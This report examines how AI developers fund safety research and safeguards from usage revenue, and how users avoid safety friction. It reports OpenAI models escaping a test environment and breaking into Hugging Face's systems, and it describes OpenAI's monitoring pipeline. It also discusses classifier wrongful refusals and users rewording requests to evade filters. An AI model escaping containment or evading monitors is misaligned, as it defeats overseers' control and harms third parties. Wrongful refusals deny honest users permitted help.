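# Funding AI safety work from usage revenue when users can avoid safety friction

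## Paid use, safety work and safety friction

Usage revenue is the money that developers of AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT earn from subscriptions, charges per unit of text, and contracts with businesses. A developer can spend part of it on making its models less dangerous. Some of that spending goes to research that customers never see, and some goes to filters, identity checks and data storage rules that take up customers' time, reduce their privacy or block answers they wanted. Customers who object can often switch such a measure off, negotiate an exemption or move to another developer. Their choices therefore affect how much money reaches safety work and how much protection it buys.

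Much of what outsiders know about where this money goes comes from one company. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published a prospectus for a share sale on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2 to include results through September. It would be the first stand-alone developer of frontier models (the most advanced ones) to list on a stock exchange, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026); OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has postponed its listing until next year. Anthropic's year has been unusual, with first-half revenue about 14 times that of the same months of 2025. The proportions in its accounts may not hold for other developers, or for Anthropic itself in 2027.

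### Ways of selling AI use

Individuals can pay a fixed monthly subscription. Many other customers pay by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. Large firms sign enterprise contracts, where they can negotiate the price and terms such as zero data retention, which means the provider does not store the customer's prompts or the model's outputs.

Enterprise customers bring in roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and Rolfes, whom Morningstar interviewed, expects usage charges to replace subscriptions. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, put the five largest customers' share at roughly 25% of revenue in the nine months to September. A buyer of that size can ask for changes to a safety measure, while a monthly subscriber can only accept it or cancel.

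How a provider charges also determines how quickly a safety measure affects revenue. When a filter blocks a subscriber's request, the provider loses no revenue that month and may save the cost of an answer. It loses revenue later if the subscriber gets annoyed and cancels. A customer who pays by the token buys fewer tokens as soon as the filter stops the work.

Many firms buy Claude through their existing cloud accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that this route supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The fees look steep, since Anthropic's payments to channel partners, which include the three cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from the first half of 2025 to the first half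 of 2026. That increase alone equals about a third of the revenue that came through the cloud companies, though other partners received some of it. A customer who moves from a direct contract to a reseller may therefore keep using the same model while leaving its developer less to spend.

### The path of a payment

Based on the proportions in Anthropic's accounts, about $15 of every $100 that firms paid for Claude in the first half of 2026 went to serving, which means running the model to answer paying customers. The other $85 is the margin, which is revenue from a unit of use minus the cost of serving it. A year earlier the margin was only $12, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Resellers' fees and marketing took roughly $19 of the $85, leaving $66. All other spending came to about $70, most of it on research and development,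 where the largest cost is computing power for training and studying new models. Anthropic therefore spent some $4 more than it received.

That last step varies from quarter to quarter. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, or about $8 of profit and then $3 of loss per $100 of revenue. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments, which costs more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

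Tom's Hardware lists serving, research and development, and sales and marketing as the three main costs, with no separate line for safety work. Safety research presumably falls under research and development, and the cost of running filters under serving. Anthropic treats its computing capacity as one shared pool and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving, so outsiders cannot use these accounts to trace money to a safety team.

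Anthropic's legal form does not set an amount for safety work either. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty leaves the people who run the company to decide the amount.

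Anthropic's money also comes from investors as well as customers. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) gives revenue of $33.2 billion and operating expenses of $34.5 billion for January to September 2026. Revenue therefore covered about 96% of operating expenses, up from about 33% in the same months of 2025, when the company had to find the rest elsewhere, mainly from investors. Much of the change came from computing costs, which fell from 201% of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% a year later, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic's usage revenue has only just become large enough to fund research of any kind, including safety research.

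### Safety research and safeguards

There are two kinds of safety work, and usage affects their costs differently. The first, safety research, aims to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems. A study of whether a model deceives its testers costs the same whether a thousand people or a hundred million later use the model. A developer can increase its research budget, and will probably want more research if it has more models, but additional customers don't raise the cost.

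A safeguard is a measure that a provider applies to a model in use, such as a filter, monitoring, an identity check or a data-retention rule. Many filters are classifiers, smaller models that check requests or answers and flag or block some of them. Designing and training a classifier is a fixed cost, but the cost of running safeguards rises with use. A classifier that reads every request needs roughly twice the computing power when the number of requests doubles. The provider also pays for an identity check on each new customer and for human review of each conversation that a classifier flags.

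A little algebra shows how the two compete for the same money. Let Q be the amount of use, p the price of a unit, c the cost of serving it and s the cost of safeguarding it. The provider then has

Q × (p − c − s)

left over for everything else, and safety research takes a lump sum F out of that. (Here c leaves out the running cost of safeguards, which a real set of accounts may well include under serving.) As Q grows, F becomes a smaller share of the total and easier to carry. Growth gives no such relief from s, which comes off every unit.

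Safeguards also impose a cost on the user, and that cost appears in nobody's accounts. Safety friction is what a safeguard costs the user. It takes a handful of familiar forms:

- Refusal: a parent asks which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed, in order to store them apart, and a classifier blocks the answer.
- Delay: a programmer waits a little longer for each reply while a classifier reads it first.
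- Lost privacy: a law firm that wants help with a client's papers has to let the provider keep a copy for some weeks.
- Paperwork: a security consultant has to prove her identity and describe her employer before a model will help her test a client's network.
- A weaker answer: a nurse asks at what dose a drug becomes toxic and gets general advice to consult a pharmacist.

All five of these users have honest purposes. They face friction because a safeguard cannot reliably distinguish them from the few people it is meant to stop. This also gives them a fair complaint and a motive to look for a way around the safeguard.

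### Avoiding a safeguard and leaving a provider

Avoidance is any way a user escapes safety friction, whether or not they keep paying the same provider. The definition covers both cases because the same complaint about a safeguard can lead to a negotiated exemption or a cancelled contract, which affect revenue and protection differently.

| What the user does | Effect on funding | Effect on protection |
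|---|---|---|
| Accepts the friction | The provider keeps the margin | The safeguard covers this user's requests |
| Switches the safeguard off and keeps paying | The provider keeps the margin | The safeguard no longer covers this user's requests |
| Leaves for another provider | The provider loses the margin | Depends on the safeguards at the new provider |

Some invented but plausible numbers make the difference concrete. A customer pays $100 a month and costs $15 to serve and $2 to safeguard. If she accepts the friction, she contributes $83 towards research and other costs. If the provider exempts her from the safeguard, she contributes $85. If she leaves, she contributes nothing. On this narrow reckoning the exempt customer is worth slightly more than the compliant one, and far more than the one who has gone, so a provider that looks only at the monthly account has a reason to grant exemptions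 freely. (A user who tricks a classifier by rewording a request saves the provider nothing, since the classifier still runs.)

The monthly account leaves out the harm that the safeguard would have prevented. Anthropic's list of risks, as Muppidi and Hirsch describe it, includes product liability and damage to its reputation from dangerous models. These harms are uncertain, arrive late if at all, and may fall mostly on third parties, while a lost contract shows up in the account within weeks.

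Many of these customers have no long-term contract and can cut or cancel their spending at any time. Anthropic has much less freedom with its own suppliers. Rijo puts the company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of them for computing, at about $895.4 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that these commitments could squeeze margins if demand slows. In that situation, losing a customer costs the provider more than the margin. The provider still has to pay for the $15 of computing power that served the customer, so it loses the whole $100, less whatever the safeguard cost to run.

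When demand exceeds capacity, a provider loses much less when a user leaves, because it can sell the freed capacity to somebody else. Anthropic reports that its demand has consistently exceeded its capacity. The threat of leaving is therefore weaker than it sounds, though it would become stronger if computing power were plentiful.

So far departures have not shrunk Anthropic's revenue. Its net revenue retention was about 900% in September 2026, meaning that a group of customers who together spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, after subtracting those who cut back or left. The figure reflects how fast the remaining customers expanded their use, but not why the others left or how much more the group would have spent with less friction. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, lists data retention for the model Claude Fable among the company's troubles in a quarter of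 slower growth, along with several unpopular models, a strong rival product and a possible seasonal dip. With so many causes acting together, the slowdown can't be used to measure how much revenue Anthropic lost to friction.

### The contrast with advertising

Users have long avoided unwelcome parts of online services, most visibly by blocking advertisements. Ad blocking is a misleading comparison for avoiding safety friction, mainly because it affects revenue differently. A news site funded by advertising sells its readers' attention, so a reader who installs an ad blocker removes the income along with the nuisance. The site still pays to serve that reader, who is therefore slightly worse for its finances than one who stays away.

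Customers pay for a model's answers rather than its safeguards, so the provider still earns revenue when a safety classifier is off. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports that Anthropic is not building an advertising network, so the company fits this pattern closely. Switching off a safeguard puts other people at risk first, whereas ad blocking first threatens the site's own income, and the provider may not notice any financial reason to object.

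The comparison with advertising applies again if a provider sells protection separately. Suppose it adds a charge reserved for safety work and lets customers decline the safeguard and the charge together. Customers who decline avoid the friction and also stop funding safety work, just as people who use ad blockers avoid ads and cut off the revenue from them. Including the cost of safety in the general price avoids this, at least while customers stay.

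Users of free versions pay nothing, so they don't help fund safety work under this scheme. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving them cost Anthropic at most $640 million in the first half of 2026. When a free user leaves because they are irritated by safety friction, the provider saves the cost of serving them but loses a possible future subscriber.

The problem thus has two parts. Can usage revenue pay for safety work at all, and can it do so while safeguards stay avoidable?

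## What safety work costs and who pays for it now

Anthropic's accounts have no line for safety work, so outsiders have to estimate its cost from the computing power that safety research uses, the number of people who do it, and the overhead that OpenAI has disclosed for monitoring its models. On the rough estimates below, safety research costs the equivalent of 2% to 3% of Anthropic's revenue. Investors paid most of that until 2026.

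### Computing power for safety research

The most direct figure is Anthropic's estimate, in an analysis of September 17, 2026, that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI used about 12%. The two shares may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research too.

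One week is a small sample because laboratories use computing power unevenly. A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, which lowers safety's share of computing power even if safety researchers use as much as before. The share can also rise without any extra safety research. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI paused much of its research computing, then prioritized safety and alignment work when moving to more secure systems, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended.) Safety's share of the work still running probably rose in those weeks because other work had stopped.

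Anthropic's 6% leaves out salaries. It probably also leaves out the classifiers that check customers' requests, since those run when the model is serving customers. The figure also depends on what the company counted as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, so Anthropic could reasonably have counted that work as safety or left it out.

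The 6% can be roughly converted into dollars. In the first half of 2026, computing of all kinds cost Anthropic about 55% of its revenue, and serving paying customers cost about 15%. If nearly all of the serving cost was computing, about 40% of revenue went to computing for research and everything else. Six percent of that is 2.4% of revenue, or about $390 million for the half-year. The 40% also includes the cost of serving free users, which was at most $640 million. Subtracting the full $640 million lowers the estimate to about $350 million. The calculation assumes that one week in mid-July resembled the six months before it, which nobody outside the company can check.

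### The people who do the research

Staff are the other large cost. A Bloomberg Opinion column, republished in Mint, reports a count of 373 people working full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000. The companies declined to give the columnist their own numbers, so the count comes from Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles for people whose work looked like safety work.

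The count could be wrong in either direction. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws), but it must have missed some people whose public profiles don't show what they work on. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply better ones. Glass.ai counted 119 people at Anthropic. The company answered that safety work is spread across all its key teams and that far more people than that spend their days reducing risk.

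That objection is plausible, since an engineer who builds classifiers into a product may appear online as just an engineer. But Anthropic has its own payroll data and could settle the question by publishing one number.

The 119 safety staff made up between 2% and 6% of Anthropic's employees, depending on when the column appeared. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, after growing by about 170% in a year, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, so it had about 2,000 a year earlier. The column appeared between those dates.

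Suppose each of them costs $1 million a year in pay and benefits. This is a round guess, and senior researchers can cost much more. The 119 would then cost $119 million a year, about a sixth of the estimated annual cost of computing. Even with three times as many people, computing would cost about twice as much as staff. Counting staff therefore leaves out most of the cost of safety research, at least at a company that gives its researchers a lot of computing power.

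Counting publications instead of people would not help much. Laboratories publish much of their safety research but little of the work that makes their best models more capable, so publication counts overstate safety's share of their work. These counts also give a short blog post the same weight as a year-long project.

Headcounts may become even less useful as AI agents take over more of the research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety research project that Anthropic ran with nine Claude agents in April 2026. The agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings. They closed 97% of the task's performance gap, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week. At the assumed salary of $1 million each, they cost about $38,000 for the week, roughly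 twice as much as the agents' computing.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are, because it leaves out the people who chose the problem and set up the experiment. The agents also had a score to check whether an idea had worked, and many AI safety questions have no such score. But where agents can do the work, a developer can do more safety research without hiring anyone. The developer then pays for computing, and a count like Glass.ai's would miss the increase.

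### Monitoring at OpenAI

Unlike a study, monitoring costs money for as long as the monitored work continues. OpenAI has given an unusually specific figure for this cost, roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to training it.

The monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. When they detect something suspicious, they pass the case to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless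 they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

As of August 18, 2026, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its model Sol. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding it for desired outcomes. OpenAI monitored every use of tools by Astra, a stronger model it had not yet released, because it had determined on August 7 that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

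The 20% therefore applies only to particular work, not to everything OpenAI's computers do. (It is also unrelated to the 20% of computing power that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023, which the column in Mint recalls.) Suppose a reinforcement learning run costs $100 million, with $60 million spent on generating the model's attempts and $40 million on updating its parameters. These numbers are invented, but the division between the two steps is real. Monitoring adds 20% of the $60 million, or $12 million, so the whole run costs 12% more.

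eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster, which is too high. Adding 20 units of monitoring to 100 units of work makes 120, and 20 is a sixth of that. The fraction is smaller again if the cluster also runs work that needs no monitoring. OpenAI adds that the cost varies substantially from one workload to another.

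This cost grows with OpenAI's own training and testing rather than with its sales. It therefore adds a term to the earlier formula for what customers' payments leave over. If R is what the developer spends on monitored inference in its own research, the money left after the lump sum F for safety research becomes

Q × (p − c − s) − F − 0.2R

The last term, R, depends on how much the developer trains its models, so a customer who switches off a safeguard or leaves doesn't directly affect it. A company that trains more each year will pay more for monitoring even if its sales don't grow.

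Monitoring customers' use as heavily would instead add to s, the cost of safeguarding each unit. Anthropic's accounts give a sense of the scale, although the 20% overhead is OpenAI's figure and might not apply to Anthropic. Serving customers cost Anthropic $15 of every $100 in revenue in the first half of 2026, so a 20% overhead would have added $3 and cut the margin from $85 to $82. A year earlier, the margin was $12 and the same overhead would have added almost $18, so Anthropic would have lost money on its sales. Whether such a safeguard is affordable depends mostly on the margin, which improved very quickly at Anthropic and could shrink again if prices fall.

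An OpenAI spokesperson told The Register that the company would not pass the costs of its new monitoring on to customers *directly*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). That wording leaves OpenAI free to raise its general prices later, but eWeek expects the overhead to reduce the company's margins instead.

If OpenAI can rent more computers, the monitoring reduces its profit or adds to its loss, and its investors bear the cost. If computers are scarce, the monitoring takes capacity away from other research and slows the company's progress. Customers see no charge for it in either case. An advantage of not billing them is that nobody has a reason to leave to escape a fee, though some may leave because of the safeguard itself.

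### Filters on customers' requests

Classifiers that check customers' requests can work in stages too, and the savings are large. Let a be the cost of the cheap first check, b the cost of the thorough second one, and r the share of requests that go on to the second check. The average overhead is

a + r × b

with a and b measured as percentages of the cost of serving a request. Suppose the first check costs 1% and the second costs 100%, because it uses a model as large as the one that wrote the answer. If one request in fifty goes to the second check, the overhead is 3%. If one in five does, it is 21%. A first check that raises too many false alarms therefore costs the provider money even when the second check clears every one of them.

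False alarms that get through both checks become wrongful refusals. These are hard to avoid because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier stops nine of them but wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the rest. It blocks about 1,000 honest requests to stop nine dangerous ones. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, over 99% of the requests it blocks are honest.

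Wrongly blocked requests cost the provider little. If it charges by the token and wrongly refuses one request in a thousand, it loses about 8 cents of an $85 margin. Customers who leave cost it far more. A firm that sends 10,000 requests a month will get about ten wrongful refusals, so nearly every large customer runs into them. If customers who bring in 1% of revenue leave as a result, the provider loses 85 cents of margin, about ten times the loss from blocked requests.

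An average refusal rate also doesn't show who bears the friction. Wrongful refusals are likely to cluster among people whose legitimate work resembles what the classifier is built to detect, such as chemists, virologists and security engineers. An office that uses a model to summarize invoices may never see one. A provider could therefore report a very low overall refusal rate even if its model is nearly useless to a small group of professionals. The rate in each line of work is more useful for funding decisions than the average.

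### The cost of incidents and delays

Some safety spending comes in bursts after something goes wrong. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Experts estimated that the computing for OpenAI's investigation cost $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The estimate excludes staff time and any costs to Hugging Face.

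The investigation was cheap next to what followed. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It also tightened the isolation of its research systems, which it says took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays". It gave no total. By December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports, the company was citing a suspension of training and evaluation as a choice that had cost it ground against competitors, made without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision that it says had nothing to do with security incidents. (Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text.)

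Anthropic's revenue gives a crude estimate of the cost of delaying new models, which safety work's share of computing power doesn't include. Quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. If all of that growth had depended on new models, and they had arrived six weeks later, revenue would have been about $2.5 billion a quarter lower for as long as growth continued at that pace. That is more than ten times the estimated quarterly cost of computing for safety research.

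The true cost of a delay is probably well below $2.5 billion a quarter. Much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from customers using existing models more, and the company lacked the capacity to meet demand anyway. A delay also costs less if competitors wait too. But even a tenth of that figure would exceed what Anthropic seems to spend on computing for safety research. For a developer that takes safety seriously, the largest safety expense may be the revenue it gives up by waiting, which would not appear in a safety budget.

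### Investors' money and customers' money

Anthropic's revenue has covered a growing share of its operating expenses since 2023. In the first three rows below, operating expenses are the sum of the revenue and operating losses in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash pile*. The last row uses figures from CNN Chile.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Operating expenses | Share that revenue covered |
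|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $592 million | 7% |
| 2024 | $386 million | $3.4 billion | 11% |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $12.6 billion | 36% |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $34.5 billion | 96% |

Anthropic's expenses for 2025 include a $1.5 billion legal settlement. Without it, revenue would have covered 41% of expenses. Anthropic's operating losses totaled $11.6 billion over the three years to the end of 2025, and investors' capital made those losses possible. Investors therefore made most of Anthropic's early safety research possible, whatever it cost.

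Anthropic's headline losses are much larger than this and have little to do with its ability to pay for research. It reported a net loss of $104.0 billion for the first nine months of 2026, of which $94.3 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, the lender's claim does too, and the company records the increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company.

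Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of September and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. At the end of June, only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*, report that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest in the first half of the year. That is more than twice the estimated cost of computing for safety research in the same months, so Anthropic could have paid for that computing from the interest on its investors' money, without using customer revenue.

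The company completed its share sale in November 2026 and expected to receive about $79.4 billion from it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that it raised another $26 billion privately from Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. Together with the September balance, these sums come to about $237 billion, before any spending since then. The private investors all make chips or memory or rent out computing power, so the company may pay some of their money back to them for equipment and services.

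None of this money has to go to safety. Anthropic says it will use it for general corporate purposes, including computing, infrastructure and hiring. In his message on the listing, chief executive Dario Amodei said the hardest safety work was still ahead. He promised to keep investing in safety research, though without giving an amount in the message as reported, and to take as long as necessary to train and release models. The company has made a related commitment of $200 million for work with governments on how AI changes economies and society, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 0.6% of its revenue over the twelve months to September, and many people would not count the work as safety research.

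Anthropic also has less cash free to spend than its reserves suggest, because about $70.7 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, were due in the twelve months after September. At the third-quarter pace, a year's revenue would be $67.8 billion, slightly less than those obligations. Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the company to recoup its spending on computing. If growth stalls, Anthropic would have to use its reserves to meet these obligations first, and safety research would compete with everything else for what remained.

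Most customer revenue comes from large firms. Those spending at least $100,000 a year brought in $12 billion in the first half of 2026, or 74% of revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. There were about 11,900 of them by the end of September, so each spent around $1 million on average in the half-year. If 2.4% of that went to computing for safety research, each contributed about $24,000. A subscriber paying an illustrative $20 a month contributes less than $3 over six months. Funding from usage therefore depends mainly on business contracts, and individual users matter much more for protection than for funding.

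### What a share of revenue would yield

Suppose Anthropic set aside a fixed percentage of its revenue for safety work. The amounts would be:

| Revenue | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: $386 million | $4 million | $19 million | $39 million |
| 2025: $4.6 billion | $46 million | $229 million | $459 million |
| January to September 2026: $33.2 billion | $332 million | $1.7 billion | $3.3 billion |
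| A full year at the pace of the third quarter of 2026: $67.8 billion | $678 million | $3.4 billion | $6.8 billion |

The same percentage of revenue raised 86 times as much in nine months of 2026 as in all of 2024. No research group can grow that fast and spend the money well. At $1 million per person, 1% of revenue at the latest pace would pay for 678 people, more than Glass.ai found at the four laboratories combined. The supply of experienced safety researchers would probably run out before the money did, although some of the money could go to computing power and AI agents.

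Setting aside a fixed share of revenue for safety does not always bring in new money. By the estimates above, Anthropic spent $350–390 million on computing for safety research in the first half of 2026 and perhaps $60 million on staff, together 2.5% to 2.8% of revenue. A 1% rule would have required less than the company was already spending. A 5% rule would have required $814 million, about $360–400 million more than it spent. The gap would be smaller if the staff count is too low, as Anthropic maintains, or if the rule also counted the cost of running safeguards.

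Whether the company can afford such a share depends on the measure of profit. Its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter was 8.4% of revenue, so new spending equal to 10% of revenue would have turned it into a loss of about $180 million. In the third quarter, an extra 5% would have raised Anthropic's operating loss from $567 million to $1.4 billion. But Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit, which leaves out shares given to employees and some other items. That profit was $4.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile, more than enough to pay the full 10%. The company's cash on hand would cover any of these amounts for years, unless its computing contracts used it up first.

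Anthropic's 6% is not directly comparable with these percentages because it is a share of research computing, not of revenue. Research computing is one cost among several, and its size relative to revenue changes fast. In the first half of 2025 computing cost Anthropic 201% of its revenue, and serving customers took 88%. That left 113% for research and other uses, so 6% of it would have equaled 6.8% of revenue. A year later the same 6% equaled 2.4%. Anthropic could have kept its promise to a safety team that asked for a constant share of research computing while the team's share of revenue fell by almost two-thirds, though the team's budget in dollars would still have grown about fivefold.

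Anthropic pays more for short-term computing capacity, so the cost of an hour on the same kind of chip can vary widely. A safety team with 6% of the chips may account for more or less than 6% of the computing bill, depending on which contracts supply its chips.

The two kinds of share also respond differently when customers leave. A safety budget set as a percentage of revenue shrinks as soon as revenue does. The five largest customers each bring in about 5% of revenue on average, so losing one would cut that budget by about 5%. A budget set as a share of research computing would not change at first, because Anthropic has already committed to pay for the computers. It might grow if the company gave the departed customer's capacity to research. A customer who switches off a safeguard but keeps paying the same price changes neither budget.

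## How users avoid safeguards, and whether they keep paying

A user who dislikes a safeguard can turn it off in the settings, negotiate an exemption, move the task to another provider, run an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), or evade the safeguard while remaining a customer. Of these, only moving the task and running an open-weight model usually reduce the provider's revenue. Firms have moved a lot of work to cheaper models since early 2026, mostly citing price and quality. Refusals probably matter more in interactive fiction, but even there the data aren't enough to separate their effect from that of price.

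### Settings that the provider offers

Google lets developers who build on its Gemini models adjust the content filters. Google's *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safety filters. In each category, a developer can block only content with a high probability of being unsafe, extend the block to medium or low probabilities, or turn the filter off. A video game developer, for example, might want characters to talk about dangerous things.

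Every adjustable safety filter is off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models themselves safe enough for most uses. Developers can't turn off protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children. Since developers don't have to do anything to go without the adjustable filters, doing so is probably very common, though Google gives no count. Google also mentions no price difference between the settings, so developers should pay the same either way.

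The filters measure how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google notes that "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up". A strict setting could block the milder sentence and allow the worse one, which gives honest developers a reason to leave the filter off.

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, is stricter. Microsoft says all customers can set how severe content must be before a filter blocks it, but they need approval to turn filters partly or fully off. Only customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program can apply. The same restriction applies to changing abuse monitoring, and the criteria are tougher for some advanced models.

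Microsoft rejects some applications to modify its content filters. In nonplasmic (2025), *Modified Content Filtering form rejected*, a customer who found the filters too strict describes being turned down after asking to remove them completely. A paying customer may therefore have to accept the friction or leave, though one case doesn't show how many requests Microsoft approves.

Approval may not end the refusals either. Yoshioka (2025) still received refusals after disabling the filters on Azure, and a moderator on Microsoft's forum attributed them to the model's own behavior. A provider can therefore lose a customer even after removing a layer of protection to keep them.

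### Exemptions negotiated by contract

Microsoft's approval process is already close to a private negotiation, because a small customer without an account team can't apply. Large buyers can also ask for different monitoring terms, a less restricted access tier (a version of a model for a defined group of customers), or zero data retention. Zero data retention became disputed when Anthropic introduced a retention rule for Claude Fable 5.

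Outsiders can't count these exemptions because the contracts are confidential. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. If all five were exempt from a safeguard, it wouldn't apply to about a quarter of paid use, measured by revenue, and the company's income would stay the same.

An exemption for a large firm may be less dangerous than the same exemption for an anonymous user, because the provider knows who the firm is and can require it to run its own monitoring in return. But a firm with thousands of employees, or one that builds the model into a product for the public, can't vouch for everyone who types a request.

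### Moving a task to another provider

Users can move a task to any other provider where they can open an account. Routing services make this particularly easy. OpenRouter, the best documented of them, gives customers one account for hundreds of models and lets them choose a model for each request.

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analyzed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, most of it from November 2024 to November 2025. Open-weight models' share of all tokens grew to about a third by the end of that period. About 52% of the open-weight tokens went to role-play, in which the model plays a character in a story or game, and another 15% to 20% went to programming. The share of role-play tokens handled by closed models, which users can reach only through a service, fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late autumn.

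The best available evidence that refusals drive some customers away comes from Aubakirova and colleagues, who attribute the popularity of open-weight models for role-play partly to their lighter content filters. But they worked only from metadata, such as the model chosen and the number of tokens, and never saw the prompts or answers. The subject categories came from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The records don't show whether a user had just received a refusal before changing models.

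Price could also explain much of the movement, because role-play is a high-volume use on which people spend little per token. Only about 15% of role-play tokens carried an "adult" label, while nearly 60% carried a label for role-playing games. This weakens the case that refusals drove the movement but doesn't rule it out, because filters can interfere with games too, especially violent ones. A better test would follow individual accounts and count how many moved to a similarly priced model soon after a refusal.

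The evidence that price matters is more direct. Models from Chinese developers, most of them open-weight, averaged about 13% of weekly OpenRouter tokens in the year that Aubakirova and colleagues studied. From February 8, 2026, their share was over 30% every week and at times reached 46%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, which gives their prices as 60% to 90% lower. In one week of July, they accounted for 57% of the tokens that US firms used on the platform, according to Fortune (2026).

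The firms that explain their choice of model cite cost and quality. Lindy, a startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and its chief executive said the switch saved millions. The delivery company DoorDash gives simpler coding work to Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, because it gets better quality at a lower cost. In the reported accounts, neither firm mentions refusals. Except in security work, ordinary programming rarely resembles the content that safety filters target, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of this shift.

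Token shares also exaggerate how much money has moved. A million output tokens cost about $0.87 on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, $15 on Kimi K3 and $50 on Claude Fable. If 57% of output tokens went to DeepSeek's model and 43% to Fable, about 2% of the money would go to DeepSeek's model. If Kimi K3 took the 57% instead, its share of the money would be about 28%.

The expensive provider loses revenue only on tokens that customers would otherwise have bought at its price. Many of the tokens would not have been bought at that price, since people use more of something when it gets cheaper. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that OpenRouter's token volume nearly tripled after March as Chinese models passed half of its usage, while its income per token fell by about 60%.

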